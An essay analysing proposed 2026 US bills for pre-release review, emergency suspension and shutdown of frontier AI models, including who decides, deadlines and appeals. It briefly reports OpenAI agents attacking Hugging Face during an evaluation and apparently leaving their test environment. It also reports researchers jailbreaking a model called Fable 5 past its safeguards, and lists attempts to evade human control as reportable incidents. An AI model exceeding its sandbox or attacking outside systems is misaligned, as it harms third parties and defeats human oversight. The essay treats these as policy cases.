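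The example assumes that everyone knows the risk, but nobody does. Suppose testers think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. The average is 1.55%, so the judge would block the model. A test that revealed the true figure would have a 50% chance of letting the judge release the model, for an expected gain of 0.65 units. A delay for testing is therefore worthwhile if the loss from waiting is smaller than that.

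It also leaves out rival developers. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, blocking this one prevents much less harm, and a decision-maker with power over only one developer can do little to stop the other release.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would replace the voluntary pre-release review with a compulsory one. According to MeriTalk, it would work like this:

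1. The Commerce Department writes rules that define which models the law covers, in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies.
2. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release.
3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if necessary.
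4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can release the model.
5. If the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer may release the model anyway.

A developer that submitted a model on 1 March would get an answer by 31 March, or by 30 April if the NSA used the extension. Under the voluntary order, by contrast, officials can ask for more time after the 30 days without breaking any rule.

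The fourth step gives the NSA most of its power. If the agency can recommend anything, including that the developer not release the model, it would measure the capability, set the threshold and choose the remedy. Developers would then, in practice, need its permission to release a model. If the agency can recommend only specific repairs, such as a stricter classifier, the developer would keep more control.

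Gottheimer argues for compulsion because responsible companies cooperate with the government but others may not. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he cites Anthropic's handling of Mythos as good conduct that the country can't rely on everyone to repeat. He also told an audience in November that outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviewers. When he announced the bill in September, he said it was not about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*.

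The bill might not have prevented the June dispute. The government had reportedly helped test Fable 5 before its release, but officials didn't learn of the jailbreak until two days afterwards. Pre-release reviews can miss problems, so officials would still need some power over models already on sale.

An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), also relied on compulsion. It would have created an office to evaluate models for national security risks and banned the release of risky ones. Congress did not pass it.

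### Who has to prove what

The fifth step puts the burden of delay on the government. American drug law once worked in a similar way. From 1938 a manufacturer could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the evidence for a sedative called thalidomide and kept asking for more data. Each new submission restarted the review period. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, and manufacturers have since had to wait for the FDA's consent.

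Gottheimer and Lawler's bill is closer to the law before 1962. The developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe if officials run out of time. That protects developers from an agency that never answers, but an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through. Five companies could submit models in the same month, and the deadline would still apply to each one.

Congress should not necessarily copy the modern drug rule for AI. A drug company can test a fixed chemical on thousands of patients and count the side effects, but an AI developer can change its model every week, and the worst harm would probably come from a rare attack on people who never used it. Developers would need about 400 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk per release was below 0.75%. They will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulated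 attacks, and someone will have to judge how much is enough.

### An emergency power with a time limit

A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with models that officials think are already dangerous. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chairs the House task force on AI, introduced it on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

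The secretary could start with a provisional order. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The order would have to describe the danger, identify any repair that would remove it and state the criteria for lifting the order. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.

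A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction after that, the secretary has to issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it as often as necessary, but only with a new finding each time.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have learned in June what it had to fix, but it could not have gone to court in time. The FRONTIER Act bars judges from reviewing a provisional order until a final one exists, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore use a provisional order to impose controls like those in June, which lasted 18 days, and lift them before any judge considered the evidence.

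The bill would also affect Anthropic's main defence, which was that other companies' weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get from sources other than AI foundation models, so GPT-5.5's ability to find a flaw would not help Anthropic. Anthropic could still point to another part of the definition, which covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". A judge might have to decide whether help from a rival's product counts as publicly available.

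For routine oversight, the bill would accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. This is similar to the judge's approach in the invented example. Licensed outside verifiers would apply this standard to the largest developers, and would have 72 hours to tell the secretary about an imminent danger. The emergency power has no such test. It requires the risk to be "material" but gives no number, so two secretaries could disagree about whether the same 0.5% estimate qualifies.

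Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop officials from using export controls to restrict models again. But the limit may leave a gap because it depends on the official's reason. A secretary who cited foreign military intelligence, as Howard Lutnick did in June, could claim to be acting for a different reason. The developer would reply that the catastrophic danger was a substantial part of the reason, which is enough for section 8 to apply.

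### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their own emergency bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as Obernolte's. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a lesser measure after a "covered incident".

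The table compares the three bills that would let officials hold back or restrict a model.

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a covered model or a substantially modified version | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage |
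| Who decides | The NSA | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What happens when time runs out | The developer may release the model | The order lapses | The order stays in force; a request for reconsideration fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days |
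| Appeal | None reported | A hearing in the department, then the federal district court in Washington after a final order | A request to the secretary within 48 hours, and a petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Publication | None reported | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift them, with redactions | The developer notifies users where practicable, and the secretary reports to Congress; no general publication |

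When officials do not act, the first two bills favour the developer and the third favours the government. A Homeland Security order also has no expiry date, so a developer that lost its appeal could have to wait indefinitely for the secretary to lift it. But the developer can go to court at once, which it could not do under Obernolte's bill.

According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the problems behind both the June shutdown and the attack on Hugging Face, but its wording may not cover either event. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. That is misuse, which does not obviously fit any kind of incident the bill covers. OpenAI's agents did behave in ways nobody intended, but this happened during an evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents in "structured testing".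 Officials could argue that the exclusion covers only controlled environments and that the agents had left theirs. Congress could settle this by specifying that an incident counts once it affects an outsider.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, describes it as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's text is stricter. Under it, a credible risk is relevant to the controls a developer must build, but the government can give an order only after an incident. Carson's version would let officials act before anyone was hurt, based on a prediction. In his endorsement, he defers to the bill on who should decide and proposes no time limit, appeal or publication rule of his own.

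### Disclosure and a bigger testing centre

Obernolte and Trahan had started with a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which they released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. For the most capable models, it relies mainly on disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large developers would publish a framework covering their risk thresholds, their safeguards and how they decide to release a model, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they deployed it. A new model would therefore trigger the reporting requirement, but the developer would decide whether to release it, so there would be no government decision that needed a deadline or an appeals process.

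The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the budget reported by the Associated Press, $10 million. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A related bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the centre test models, in classified settings if necessary, but only under voluntary agreements. The centre would have no power to act on any danger it found, even one the NSA had missed.

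Moran's separate bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have the Commerce Department set capability thresholds and choose which models to cover. Developers of those models would have seven days to report events such as an attempt to evade human control or a theft of parameters, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would then have to tell leaders in Congress about the most serious reports within 48 hours. The bill would not give anyone new power to stop a model, but whoever has that power would learn of the danger sooner.

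### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills so it wouldn't have to go through as many as eight committees at once (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

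Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The most disputed part would block, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The later FRONTIER Act would block a narrower set of state laws, but with no end date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the laws in Illinois and New York.

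Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission on AI did not support the June draft. Two of the commission's three chairs, Gottheimer and Lieu, then introduced the bills described above. Their party will control both chambers from January, so their bills may now have a better chance of passing than Obernolte's. But any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

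The new House majority hasn't settled which of its members should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, has left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Measures short of a shutdown

In June the Commerce Department chose a remedy that took Fable 5 away from everyone. Lieu and Moran's bill lists gentler measures, along with suspension and shutdown, that Homeland Security should consider when it writes rules for developers. A company could slow a model down, limit its computing power or users, disable one capability, or move essential services to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict particular users, uses or means of access, or allow a model to operate only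 with certain safeguards.

The case for such measures is that they make an official's mistake less harmful. In the invented example, a model with a 2% risk produces an expected loss of 2.5 units if the developer releases it, and no gain or loss if officials block it. Suppose that disabling the model's hacking skills keeps 1.2 units of the benefit and reduces the risk to 0.2%. The expected harm falls to 0.4 units, which leaves society 0.8 units better off than blocking the model would.

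Officials could have told Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until Anthropic had a better classifier. Anthropic already does this with requests its classifier blocks. Programmers would have lost some help, with little effect on students and translators.

The right measure depends on the danger. A rate limit helps against an attacker who needs many attempts to get past a classifier, but does little against one who can open new accounts or needs only a single answer. None of these measures works on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

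Mild powers can also cause trouble because they are easy to use. An official who would hesitate to shut down a popular product might order small changes to it every month, and the developer might accept them all to avoid a dispute. Minor orders therefore need written reasons and expiry dates too.

Under both emergency bills, the government could not use its emergency powers to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to require such repairs earlier. For example, if an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed half of all suspicious accounts, the auditor could recommend a repair, but the secretary could not use the emergency power to require one unless the danger was imminent. A power to set a repair deadline and fine companies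 that miss it would deal with the problem while it was still easy to fix.

### Regulating companies instead of models

All these emergency powers require someone to identify a dangerous model. Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, would rather regulate the companies that build the models. One reason is that a model is hard to define, because developers keep changing it and can sell it in several forms, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A regulator that approves one version may have to start again a month later, whereas a company's security team and procedures for approving releases change more slowly.

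Companies can also cause harm before there is a product to review. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A law that applies only when a product is released would not have covered this test, but a regulator that supervised OpenAI as a company could have inspected the test environment in advance.

The FRONTIER Act bases much of its routine oversight on company size. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, argues that the same rules should not apply to every developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Those that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. A licensed verifier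 would continuously assess those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Revenue and spending are easier to check than a model's hacking ability.

Size is an imperfect guide to danger, though, because a small company can train a strong model on a larger model's answers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. If smaller models became dangerous, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law, whereas the European Commission can designate such models individually.

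Company rules also don't give officials a way to respond on the evening someone reports a serious jailbreak. Officials can't tell whether a particular model is dangerous just from how well its developer is run. The two approaches work better together, with supervision of companies to reduce the number of emergencies and a narrow power over individual models to handle the rest. Judging companies also carries the risk that officials may start to judge a developer by whether they like it rather than by whether it has good controls, as the Pentagon arguably did with Anthropic.

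### Four candidates for the last word

If the developer makes the final decision, the people deciding can see the evidence and act on it within hours. They can also stop a release without having to prove anything. But the developer bears only part of the harm, so it will accept too much risk even if its tests are perfect. Supporters can reply that the law should make it bear more. In the invented example, a developer that had to pay two-thirds of the cost of a catastrophe, rather than a tenth, would stop at the same 0.75% threshold as the judge. This works for harms a company can afford. Bankruptcy caps what it pays for larger ones, so liability is weakest for the disasters that matter most here.

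A civilian regulator, such as a stronger CAISI within the Commerce Department, could weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks. It could consider biological risks alongside hacking, hold hearings and publish its reasons. Critics expect it to be slow, short of experts and too cautious, because people notice a disaster it failed to prevent but not a useful product it delayed. More money and fixed deadlines would help with the delays and the shortage of experts, and a court-enforceable duty to weigh benefits in writing would help with the excess caution. None of this would make the regulator independent of the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce has to consult the under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement, so a political appointee could overrule the technical staff. Congress could at least require the secretary to publish the staff's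 conclusion with the order.

The NSA can test a model against attack methods that it can't share with anyone else, and it may know which foreign agencies are trying to use the model. No civilian office or auditor can match this in cybersecurity. But the NSA might want a powerful hacking model for its own operations. It also works in secret, so the public would struggle to notice if it became too strict or too lenient. The best answer is to limit the NSA to measuring what a model can do and reporting the result to a civilian official, who would choose the remedy and explain it. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill doesn't limit the NSA this way, because it generally makes the agency's recommendations binding. The NSA has a smaller advantage in biological weapons, where it would need help from other agencies.

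Judges are the most independent of the four. The president can't dismiss them, and they have to hear both sides and give reasons. But they are badly placed to decide first, because they can't test a model and normally wait for someone to sue. The timing can also be tight. After Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March, Judge Lin took 17 days to issue her first order, about as long as the entire June shutdown lasted.

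Supporters of a larger role for judges can answer that a court only has to check whether the official acted within the law and had evidence for the order, not decide how dangerous the model is. Judges do this regularly in other fields, sometimes with classified material. Congress could let officials act immediately and require a judge to review the order within a week. That would have brought the June evidence before a judge while Fable 5 was still offline, though it wouldn't help in cases where officials had wrongly allowed a model.
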